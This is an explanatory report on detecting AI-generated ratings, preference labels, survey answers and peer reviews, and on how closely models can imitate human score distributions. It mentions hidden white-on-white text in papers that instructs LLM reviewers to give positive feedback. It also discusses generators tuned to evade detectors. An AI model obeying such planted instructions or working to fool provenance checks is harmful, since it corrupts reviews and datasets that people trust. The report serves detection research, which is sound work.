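# Can AI Involvement in Ratings and Feedback Still Be Detected When the AI Is Optimized to Look Human?

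## What is being detected, and how detection is scored

Provenance detection is the task of deciding whether a person or an AI system produced a given rating, answer or text. These items are often very short, such as a choice between two chatbot replies, a point on a seven-point scale, or a score for a conference paper, with or without a written comment. Companies and researchers collect such judgments through many routes, here called feedback channels, and generally assume that a person is responding. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now supply any of these judgments in seconds. The generator is the AI system that produces the judgments, and the detector is the procedure that tries to identify them as AI-produced. Detection gets harder once somebody prompts or trains the generator to pass as human.

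### The feedback channels

Developers use preference labels to train chatbots, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. Annotators rank a model's possible outputs. The developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They use the combined rankings to build a reward model, which assigns a score to any output, and then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs more often. If annotators secretly have a chatbot do the ranking, the reward model will reflect an AI system's preferences while the developers believe it reflects people's.

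They might not notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted preference labels on purpose and found that one-sixth to one-third of them had to be bad before the reward signal halved. The standard accuracy measure hardly moved in the meantime. So a few percent of bad labels probably won't wreck a reward model, but the usual check gives little warning of a larger share. (AI labels are not the same as corrupted ones. They would often agree with people, which could make them harder still to spot.)

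Crowd ratings come from paid workers on platforms like Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, who do tasks such as labeling toxic comments and grading search results. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an LLM's labels may be more accurate than a worker's and still defeat the purpose, because the buyer wanted a range of human opinions.

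Behavioral scientists use the same platforms for surveys and experiments. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that AI answers can hide real differences between respondents, because they vary less than people's answers and lean toward the norms of Western, educated, rich countries. The damage varies by study. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) cite one simulation in which a 10% share of AI-assisted answers shrank a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which a 4.4% share inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

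Leaderboard votes rank the AI models themselves. On Arena, the best-known such site, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a strength, chosen so that the gap between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. Every major lab uses the site, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, and its paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year at the current rate. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking, which is not many. Even on a mature leaderboard, a small number of votes can matter. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of votes can change the top of the ranking. This is a worst case, since the researchers looked for the votes that mattered most, but a cheat would look for them too.

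Peer review decides which research gets published and strongly affects careers and funding. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers. Undisclosed AI use can make reviews vulnerable to manipulation. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that some authors have hidden white-on-white text in their papers that instructs any LLM to give positive feedback. An editor who believes that a person wrote the review has no reason to suspect this.

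### Did a person take part, form the judgment, and judge well?

"Was this AI?" runs together three questions. Did a person take part? Did that person form the judgment? And is the judgment any good?

ICML's rules distinguish using an LLM to word a review from using one to judge the paper. The conference ran two policies side by side, a conservative one that banned LLMs and a permissive one. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their own prose, but they could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer could therefore have a chatbot clean up her rough notes, because she formed the judgment herself, even if the final sentences were largely the chatbot's. Her colleague would break the rule if he asked the chatbot what was wrong with the paper and rewrote the answer in his own words. A detector that examines wording has only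 indirect evidence about which of them broke the rule.

Detecting AI use in a review is separate from judging the review's quality. ICML's organizers penalized several hundred reviewers for using LLMs after agreeing not to, but Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues wrote in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they were making no judgment about the quality of the flagged reviews. They were wise not to, given the results of King and Worthington (2026). *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts. The AI reviews did better on every criterion and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. ICML's own experiment also gives little sign that looser rules distort outcomes. Kim and colleagues report that papers assigned at random to the two policies had nearly the same mean score (3.31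 under the ban, 3.32 under limited permission) and acceptance rate (27.0% and 26.5%). But many reviewers broke the rule they were under, so the experiment measures the effect of the policies, not of AI use itself.

Feedback written by a human may not reflect a considered opinion either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without holding any real view, or make one up on the spot. In Wu's experiment with human participants, 91% of secretly swapped preferences went unnoticed.

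Even when an AI's judgment is good, it can matter that a human didn't make it. Coyne argues that this depends on what the annotators are for. Sometimes they extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and a machine that applies company policy faithfully would seem to do this as well as a person. Sometimes they supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, accuracy is what counts, but if it concerns what a community believes, an AI answer is at best a guess about the people the survey meant to ask. And sometimes annotators have authority because they are a representative sample of the public. An AI label has no standing in that role, however sensible it is. Who made the judgment matters most for community opinion and authority, where there is also no answer key for catching fakes.

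Human involvement in a response is a matter of degree. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a respondent who asks a chatbot and enters its answers by hand with a fully autonomous agent, a program that reads the survey page, plans its next step and clicks. The respondent can reject a silly answer before submitting it, and a test for the presence of a human will not detect that they used a chatbot. No human checks the agent's answers, but the agent has to operate a browser, which can leave traces in timing, pasting and page interactions.

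AI may also help with only a small part of the work. Sehgal and colleagues matched workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records and found that 40% of the assisted submissions involved only a single exchange with the chatbot. Just over half of them involved bounded responses, such as ratings or multiple-choice answers, which give a text detector no text to analyze.

### Four levels of opponent

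How well detection works depends heavily on how hard the other side is trying.

1. **A careless user of a default model** pastes in the task and submits whatever comes back. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, simulate this "most disengaged reviewer" by giving an LLM only the paper and the conference's guidelines.
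2. **A user who prompts for human-like answers** tells the model to play a person, perhaps of a given age and sex.
3. **A model trained on human ratings** has learned from real examples how often people give each score (the score distribution) and, with more difficulty, which items they give it to.
4. **A model trained against the detector** gets the detector's verdicts as part of its training signal, and its developer keeps adjusting it until the flags stop.

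Every level above the careless user counts as an adaptive generator. Training takes much more effort than prompting. Anyone with a chatbot can write a prompt, but training requires a collection of human ratings and some skill. Training against a detector also requires access to the detector or to a decent imitation of it.

A detection result holds only for the level that the researchers tried. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine survey agents on a questionnaire, each given a demographic persona and told to identify as human. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. This is useful evidence about prompted agents but no evidence about trained ones because, as the researchers acknowledge, they neither fine-tuned the models on human responses nor optimized them against the checks.

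People can also use the generator in different ways. Zhang and colleagues call a strategy naive if the worker answers some questions honestly and guesses or copies an LLM on the rest. A more elaborate strategy is to work out an honest answer to every question and then blend it with the LLM's. They consider this impractical for someone who only wants to save effort. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out the strategy for someone who wants to manipulate a result.

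### Error rates and AUROC

Li and colleagues formally define detection for judgments without text. The detector receives a group of judgments from one source, each consisting of a candidate (the thing judged) and its score. It returns the estimated probability that an LLM produced the group, and if that probability reaches a threshold τ, it flags the group as AI-generated. The group size is the number of judgments in the group, which can be one or everything a reviewer or annotator has submitted.

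Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold τ. The true positive rate is the share of AI items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human items that it flags. Raising τ can lower either rate but cannot increase it. The true positive rate should be reported with the false positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%.

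AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random AI item a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing detectors but can badly mislead anyone who wants to use one. If 5% of human raters score above every AI item and the other 95% score below every AI item, the AUROC is 0.95. Yet any threshold low enough to catch a single AI item also wrongly flags that 5% of human raters.

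A threshold that produces no false positives in past data can still produce them in new data. Saha and colleagues set the thresholds of three open-source text detectors so that they flagged no human reviews in a calibration set. In the evaluation, the best of the three still flagged 0.2% of human-written reviews and caught only 70% of the fully AI-generated ones. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, one needs about 3,000 independent human items with no false flags.

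What counts as an error also depends on the rule in force. In the same evaluation, the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero labeled as AI 3.1% and 3.4% of the reviews that people had written and an LLM had polished. Those labels are false positives if the rule allows polishing but correct if it bans all AI use, in which case the errors are the polished reviews labeled as human.

### Base rates and penalties

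Neither error rate answers what an editor wants to know on seeing a flag: how likely is it that this item really is AI? That depends on the base rate, the share of AI items in the whole pool. With base rate *b*, true positive rate *TPR* and false positive rate *FPR*,

share of flagged items that are AI = (*b* × *TPR*) / (*b* × *TPR* + (1 − *b*) × *FPR*).

Suppose that 1% of items are AI, which is the rate of assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues measured on Prolific, and that the detector catches 95% of them. Among 10,000 items, it flags 95 of the 100 AI items. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 99 of the 9,900 human items, so only about 49% of its 194 flags are correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 10 human items, and about 91% of its flags are correct.

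| False positive rate | Human items flagged per 10,000, if 1% are AI | Flags that are right, if 1% are AI | Flags that are right, if 10% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 297 | 24% | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 91% | 99% |

The same detector can therefore be respectable where AI use is common and close to a coin toss where it is rare.

A flag no more reliable than a coin toss may be tolerable if it only prompts a second look. Dropping flagged items from a dataset is riskier, since the people whose items are removed may differ from those who stay. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In peer review, a flag can lead to punishment. ICML rejected 497 papers because a reviewer tied to each one had broken the no-LLM rule, and ICLR, another large machine-learning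 conference, announced penalties for reviewers who hide their LLM use.

At a large conference, even a tiny false positive rate leads to wrongful accusations. NeurIPS had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, and Saha and colleagues calculate that a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 75 wrongful accusations, and 3% would mean 2,250. ICML set a much stricter standard. It used hidden instructions in the papers instead of a general text detector, and designed the scheme so that the chance of even one false positive across roughly 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000, or around one in 500 million per review. A person then checked every flag by hand. This strictness meant that the scheme missed a great many cases. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under ICML's ban on LLM use, while 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey said they had used an LLM.

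## Recognizing an AI judge from its scores alone

A text detector cannot identify an AI judge when a preference labeler only clicks on the better of two answers, or when a reviewer who got her scores from a chatbot writes "N/A" in the comment box. Judgment detection, which Li and colleagues defined, covers these cases because it uses only the scores and the rated content. The judgments can be ratings, choices between two candidates, or rankings of several.

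### Two kinds of clue

LLMs that review papers tend to score generously, avoid extreme scores and report high confidence. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave ICLR papers a mean score of 4.3, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A GPT model averaged 6.8, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and Llama and Qwen models both averaged 7.9, with even less spread. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whether human reviewers had thought it good or bad.

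Confidence ratings can be even more lopsided. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models review 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, where reviewers rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Under the more detailed of two prompts, DeepSeek-V3 chose 4 in 99% of its reviews, compared with 46% for human reviewers.

Other clues appear only when one compares the scores with the content. LLM judges have a well-documented tendency to give higher scores to long answers, elaborate sentences, confident wording and neat formatting, even when these add nothing. A run of top marks that all went to the longest answers is therefore more suspicious than a single top mark, which is little evidence of who gave it.

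In a pilot experiment, Li and colleagues trained two small language models, RoBERTa and Longformer, to recognize AI judges from the scores alone. Both did very well on datasets with five scores per judgment and badly on datasets with one. Five scores can form a combination that is typical of LLMs, which a single score can't. Adding the rated text should have helped in the hard cases by revealing how scores relate to content, but performance did not improve. Apparently the small models couldn't extract that relationship from raw text.

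### How J-Detector works

J-Detector, the method that Li and colleagues built in response, measures the text first and gives the measurements to a simple classifier.

1. The first inputs are the scores. A NeurIPS review supplies five (overall rating, confidence, soundness, presentation and contribution), while a pairwise comparison supplies one.
2. A program measures linguistic features of the rated content: its length, the variety of its vocabulary, its readability, the complexity of its sentences, and how often it contains hedges ("possibly") and connectives ("moreover"). If the judgment compares several candidates, the program also records the differences between them.
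3. A small LLM, Qwen-3-8B, rates the same content for style, wording and format, and on the dimensions that the original judge used. LLMs share many biases, so these ratings give a rough idea of what an AI judge would have said.
4. A classifier turns all these numbers into a single one, *z*, which is higher the more the judgment resembles an LLM's. It consists of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the score is above 3 and whether the text is longer than 200 words. Li and colleagues tried three standard versions (random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost) and trained each on judgments of known origin.
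5. J-Detector adds up the evidence from the *k* judgments in the group: score(*G*) = *z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₖ.

DeepSeek's confidence ratings show why the last step helps. A rule that flags any review with a confidence of 4 would catch 99% of DeepSeek's reviews but also 46% of the human ones. A rule that flags a reviewer only after four 4s in a row would still catch DeepSeek 96% of the time and flag about 4.5% of human reviewers. The 4.5% figure assumes that a person's scores are independent. They probably aren't, because some people put 4 every time, so the real false positive rate would be higher.

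The sum also assumes that one source produced the whole group. If a worker asks a chatbot about one item in four and does the rest herself, her own answers would pull the total back toward human.

### Results on JD-Bench

Li and colleagues tested the method on JD-Bench, a benchmark they built from human judgments in four public datasets and judgments of the same kinds of content by 20 models. Nine of the models are commercial (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and eleven are open (from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families). The main experiment used groups of four judgments.

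Besides AUROC, the table gives F1, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of flags that are correct. F1 is high only if both are high. When half of the items are AI, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 67%. The ranges cover J-Detector's three classifiers.

| Dataset | What the judge provides | AUROC, RoBERTa on scores alone | AUROC, J-Detector | F1, J-Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
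| HelpSteer2 | Five ratings of a chatbot's answer | 0.996 | 1.00 | 99.5–99.8% |
| NeurIPS reviews | Five scores for a paper | 0.994 | 0.997–0.999 | 97.0–98.7% |
| ANTIQUE | A relevance ranking of three answers | 0.57 | 0.91–0.93 | 82.6–85.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | One comparison of two answers, from −3 to 3 | 0.65 | 0.73–0.77 | 68.1–74.0% |

J-Detector and RoBERTa are both nearly perfect on HelpSteer2 and the NeurIPS reviews, even though RoBERTa gets no information about the content, because the pattern among the five scores is enough. J-Detector is more useful on ANTIQUE, where RoBERTa does little better than guessing. Asking an LLM whether a person or an LLM had produced the scores was useless on all four datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

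Li and colleagues also checked which inputs mattered most to the classifier. The raw scores ranked high, consistent with the RoBERTa results. The strongest biases involved complexity on HelpSteer2 and the judge's stated confidence on the NeurIPS reviews. At a group size of 16, removing the linguistic features lowered F1 by 5.3%, and removing the second model's ratings as well lowered it by 12.3%.

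The detector does worst on HelpSteer3, the dataset most like the preference labels in RLHF. Its AUROC there is 0.77, which is too low to justify accusing an annotator. Even the near-perfect results on other datasets don't show how many honest people the detector would flag at a strict threshold.

### What makes AI scores easier or harder to detect

Detection improves greatly when the detector examines larger groups of judgments. On HelpSteer3, F1 rises from 63.9% for single judgments to 85.0% for groups of 16. A detector therefore has plenty of evidence about someone who labels hundreds of comparisons, but almost none about a leaderboard visitor who votes once.

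Detection also improves when judgments include more scores or use a finer scale. When Li and colleagues kept only one of the five NeurIPS scores, F1 fell from 97.2% to 72.3%. When they merged HelpSteer3's seven-point scale into three points (one answer is better, the other is better, or they are about equal), F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%. They offer a formula that relates these factors to the distance between human and AI scores. The merged scale closely resembles a leaderboard vote, so scores alone probably can't reveal an AI judge on a leaderboard unless many votes come from the same account.

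The best figure for HelpSteer2, 99.8%, is for detecting a single AI judge. When Li and colleagues mixed judgments from up to ten models in both the training and the test data, F1 fell as low as 66.9%. This is the most worrying result, because a labeling company doesn't know which chatbot its workers are using, which makes the mixed setting the realistic one. The drop was much smaller for the NeurIPS reviews, which suggests that LLMs are more alike in how they review papers than in how they rate chatbot answers.

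Of the 20 judges, those that ranked higher on human preference, as measured by Arena votes, were also harder to detect. Commercial models were generally harder to detect than open ones, and within the Llama and Qwen families, larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones. Models trained for reasoning or judging were also harder to detect. These results make sense, since a model that has learned what people like will tend to score things as people do. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier.

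In a more recent study, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro review 300 ICLR papers. Gemini was still generous, with a median score of 6 for rejected papers and 8 for accepted ones. But GPT-5.4 and Claude had medians of 4 and 6, the same as the human reviewers, and their scores on rejected papers and ordinary accepted ones did not differ significantly from the human average. A detector that looked for generous reviewers would therefore catch only Gemini. The models did differ from people in other ways. None of them used either end of the 0-to-10 scale, and although human reviewers scored papers chosen for talks significantly higher than those chosen for posters, none of the models did. But each model gave only one review per paper, so an absence of extreme scores is weak evidence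 that any individual reviewer is an AI.

Changing the prompt can also change the clues. Żurawicki and colleagues gave their models two versions of the reviewing instructions. DeepSeek gave 59% of papers an 8 under one version and 93% under the other. GPT-5 shifted less in the same direction, with its most common score going from 6 to 7. Only GPT-5's scores agreed meaningfully between the two prompts. Li and colleagues used one prompt per dataset, so their results don't show whether J-Detector would still work if someone reworded the prompt without trying to evade detection.

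AI use is also harder to detect from scores when a person decides the final score. On ICLR 2025 papers written without detectable AI help, reviews generated entirely by GPT-4o gave scores 1.6 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. Sharma and colleagues then looked at real reviews from 2024 and 2025 whose vocabulary suggested AI assistance. These reviews gave scores only about 0.24 points higher than the other reviews of the same papers, and their scores still separated good papers from bad ones to some degree. A reviewer who uses AI this way may have broken a conference's rules, but her scores are mostly her own, so they provide little evidence for a score-based detector.

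Finally, J-Detector needs many training examples. Li and colleagues trained it on more than 60,000 judgments per dataset. When they allowed only 60 training examples, to simulate a new conference or review form, it reached 64.4% on peer reviews, compared with 67.2% for a text detector and 74.6% for the two combined. The combination also helped when they removed the text from 15% of the reviews, reaching 99.3% against 90.5% for the text detector alone. Scores are therefore useful additional evidence when comments are available.

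### Comparing workers with each other

Zhang and colleagues do without training examples by checking whether workers agree with each other in ways that an LLM's labels don't account for. The buyer first has an LLM label the questions, then groups them by label. Within each group, the method gives a worker credit when her answer matches another worker's answer to the same question, and subtracts credit when it matches the other worker's answer to a different question. Two people who read the questions will agree more often on the same question than on different ones. If a worker copies an LLM, her answers will match the other worker's about as often on different questions as on the same one, because every question in the group has the same LLM label, so credit and penalty roughly cancel.

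They tested this on 10,461 preference comparisons, replacing some of the human labelers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4 or answered carelessly. The average AUROC was 0.85, against 0.65 to 0.70 for four older methods. That is higher than J-Detector's 0.73 to 0.77 on HelpSteer3, but the datasets differ, and this method had about 180 answers from each worker rather than J-Detector's four. It needs several people to answer each question, and it works best when the buyer correctly guesses which LLM the workers copied. It covers only workers who copy or answer carelessly, so, like J-Detector, it wasn't tested on an AI that was trying to answer like a person.

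### Judges that try to look human

Li and colleagues did not try to disguise the AI judges in JD-Bench. They used ordinary prompts containing the content, a scoring rubric and an output format. They did not ask or train any model to imitate a human rater, or show it human scores to copy. Of the four levels of opponent, the near-perfect results apply to the careless user of a default model.

There has been little follow-up work. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 studies selected from 863, and J-Detector is the only method it discusses for detecting automated judgments. There seems to be no published test of J-Detector against an adaptive generator.

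The *PRAIB* results for one model, OpenReviewer, give a hint of what such a test might find. OpenReviewer is a small Llama model that its developers fine-tuned on real peer reviews to write good reviews, not to evade detection. Its scores for papers cluster around 5 and 6 and hardly change with the prompt. It almost never reported a confidence of 3 or lower, which human reviewers do 42% of the time. So training on human reviews can leave an obvious clue in place, at least when developers aren't trying to remove it.

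Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, ran the best test so far of whether bounded responses alone can reveal an AI built to pass as human. They used survey questions instead of ratings, asking 914 people on Prolific 11 questions from the psychology of cognitive bias. One asks whether a roulette wheel that has just landed on blue four times will land on red or blue next. Another offers a choice between a sure loss of $800 and an 85% chance of losing $1,000. They put the same questions to 12 LLMs and trained a random forest to tell the people from the LLMs. It classifies each set of answers by whether it looks like a person's, not by whether the answers are right or biased.

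Dgani and colleagues also included a system that the political scientist Sean Westwood designed to pass as a survey respondent. It gives each simulated person an age, education, income and party, and keeps a record of earlier answers so that later ones stay consistent. They removed the "I don't know" option from its instructions, because 84 of its 200 simulated people had used it and no human had. The classifier, which had never trained on this system's answers, still reached an AUROC of 0.983. The average over all 13 AI respondents was 0.993, and it was the same with only three questions.

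A classifier trained only on older models reached 0.991 on three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, which counts against the idea that better models will inevitably blend in. But Westwood's system relies on prompting an older model, o4-mini, and nobody had trained it on human answers to these questions or against this classifier. The false positive rate is also too high for automatic penalties. At a threshold that catches 95% of AI respondents, the classifier flags 1.3% of human respondents on average, so if 1% of respondents were AI, only about 42% of its flags would be correct.

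Dgani and colleagues could choose questions on which people and LLMs differ, but a conference has to ask its reviewers about the papers it receives. A labeling company could mix a few such questions into its comparisons. That would catch an autonomous agent, but a worker could answer those questions herself and use a chatbot for the comparisons. The company would then have to detect the AI from the ratings themselves, which may not be possible on some tasks. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), an LLM was statistically indistinguishable from human annotators on film ratings, though not on fact-checks of political claims.

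## How closely models can copy human ratings

A generator can copy some features of human ratings well and others badly, so how well it passes as human depends on which features the detector compares.

### What a copy has to match

From roughly the easiest to the hardest, the features are:

1. How often each score appears overall.
2. The spread of scores. People disagree about the same item, and so do people of the same age or party. Matching the overall frequencies fixes the overall spread, but not the spread within each item or group.
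3. Correlations among dimensions. A reviewer who finds a paper unsound rarely gives it a high overall rating.
4. The dependence of scores on content. A copy has to favor the same items that people favor, and by about as much.
5. One rater's consistency over time. A harsh reviewer usually stays harsh, and someone who rates an item twice gives similar scores, though not always identical ones.

A generator can match the frequencies of human ratings perfectly without using the content of what it rates. Suppose human reviewers accept 50 strong papers and reject 50 weak ones. A generator that tosses a coin for each paper would also accept about half, but its decisions would be unrelated to the papers' quality.

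| | Strong, accept | Strong, reject | Weak, accept | Weak, reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Coin-tossing generator (on average) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Both accept half of the papers. To measure how far apart they are, one can use total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that two sources assign to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes:

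TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

A TV of 0 means the sources are identical, and a TV of 1 means they never overlap. The TV is 0 for the recommendations alone but 0.30 for papers and recommendations together, because people accept a strong paper or reject a weak one 80% of the time, while the coin does so 50% of the time. A detector can catch this generator only if it has the papers as well as the recommendations, and enough reviews.

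*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) similarly distinguishes three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model's average score is close to the human average, that its score for each paper is close to the human score, and that it ranks the papers in a similar order.

### Assigning personas

The simplest way to get closer to human answers is to give the model a persona, such as a 45-year-old Republican with a high-school diploma, and vary it for each simulated rater. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this method on ChatGPT 3.5 in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They described each of 7,530 real American National Election Study respondents to the model and had it answer as that person 30 times. The questions asked how warmly they felt toward groups such as Muslims, Christians or the Republican Party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

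For all 11 groups, the simulated mean fell within one standard deviation of the human mean, though that is a lenient standard when human answers vary so widely. The order of the groups was also largely right. But the simulated answers varied much too little. The standard deviation of the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one was 31.4 among humans and 16.1 among the simulated respondents. A researcher planning a study of that gap from the simulated data would conclude that 16 participants were enough, while the human data imply 129.

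The simulations also exaggerated differences between groups. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats do, and errors of this kind reached 10 to 20 points. Bisbee and colleagues used regressions to estimate how each trait, such as age or education, related to the answers when the other traits were held fixed. The human and simulated results differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in about a third of those the relationship went in the opposite direction.

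The model's answers varied too little partly because they depended mostly on politics. A persona that listed only political traits was about as accurate as one that also listed age, sex, race, education, marital status and income. Real people with the same politics still differ for many other reasons. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, increased the spread, but the added variation was random and didn't come from those other reasons.

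ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, so these figures are not an estimate of what a current model would do. They do show why a detector should check more than averages.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

An LLM may know how a group's opinions vary and still fail to reproduce that variety when it answers one question at a time. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) separated these two abilities in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five models to match the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or people from a particular country. The questions came from two collections of opinion polls and a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books.

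The researchers obtained each model's distribution in three ways. In the first, they read the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, which determine how often it would give each answer if asked many times. In the second, the model wrote out 30 answers in a row. In the third, it stated the percentages. The table shows the average TV distance from the human answers, so lower is better.

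| Method | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the model's own answers | 0.550 | not reported | 0.495 |
| Thirty answers in a row | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |

The first method did worse than giving every answer the same probability, which would score 0.363 and requires no knowledge of the group. The models put nearly all their probability on one or two answers, even in a toy experiment where the prompt included how often a biased coin landed heads.

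The stated percentages matter most for detection because an ordinary program can sample answers from them. This method uses the model's information about people while avoiding its tendency to repeat the most likely answer. But a TV of 0.226 means that more than a fifth of the answers would have to change to match the human distribution. The models also did worse on books than on politics and culture. Preferences between chatbot replies are probably more like taste in books than party politics, so preference labels may be harder to imitate.

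### Fine-tuning on human answers

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, works better than prompting. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP from US opinion polls. Its training part contains 3,229 multiple-choice questions, with the distribution of answers from each of 22 groups defined by such traits as region, education and ideology. They trained four open models to reproduce those distributions by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

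D(*p*_human ‖ *p*_model) = Σ *p*_human(*a*) log [*p*_human(*a*) / *p*_model(*a*)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers *a*. The penalty is large when many people choose an answer that the model considers unlikely, so the model can't do well by always giving the most popular one.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on questions left out of training, using Wasserstein distance. Unlike TV, this measure depends on how far apart the answers are, so mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" adds less to the distance than mistaking it for "very unlikely". They also estimated a human floor, the distance between the original respondents' answers and those of a random resample of the same people. The figures below are for the largest model, Llama 3 70B.

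| Source of answers | New topics, same polling organization | Different polling organization |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Human resample | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning closed 41% of the gap between the best prompt and the human floor on new topics, and about half of it on the other organization's survey. The fine-tuned model is still about three times as far from the human answers as a second sample of people would be. More training data would help slowly. For a smaller model, Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance to about 0.07.

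With the smallest model, training closed 38% to 54% of the gap to the floor for each of the 22 subgroups. For age groups absent from the training data, it closed about 45% on average. The model also learned how groups relate to each other. When the prompt named a level of education, the model's answers were closer to those of people with similar schooling than to those of people with very different schooling, as human answers are. The untrained model did not follow this pattern.

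However, Suh and colleagues trained on groups' answers to one question at a time, which doesn't show the model which answers tend to come from the same person. Suppose half of the public supports policy A, half supports policy B, and 90% of people support both or neither. A generator that draws each answer separately would match both frequencies but support exactly one of the policies half of the time, compared with 10% for people. A questionnaire with several related questions could therefore expose the generator even if its answers to each question matched the human frequencies.

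Training on individuals' behavior could fix this. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted human choices better than the specialized models that psychologists had built for the individual tasks.

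The main dispute over Centaur is whether it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behavior without cognition, and notes that its developers had already toned down their claim to a unified model of the mind by the time of publication. A detector has only behavior to work from, so this objection does not suggest that an imitator would be easier to catch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) is more relevant to detection. It suggests that Centaur's good predictions may partly reflect patterns specific to the training dataset. If so, a model trained this way might imitate people well on familiar tasks but poorly on a new rating form. The developers do not seem to have published a reply to either critique.

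LLMs are also known to react to small changes in the wording of a question and to lean toward socially approved answers. Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, who are building a survey panel that combines people and LLMs, write in *Hybrid Panels* (2026) that it is an open question how far training on survey data can reduce such biases.

### AI reviewers in 2026

Current models are far more knowledgeable than ChatGPT 3.5, but their default scores still vary too little. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, where ratings run from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers of the same papers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6 Astra gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers in the main sample, and a 1 or a 2 to 18 of 20 papers that had won awards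 elsewhere.

Telling the models what distribution to aim for did not help. Guo told two versions of Claude Opus that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that they should give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30%. Opus 4.6 then gave those ratings to 92% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 to 12%. Each model reviewed one paper at a time, so it could not adjust for the ratings it had already given.

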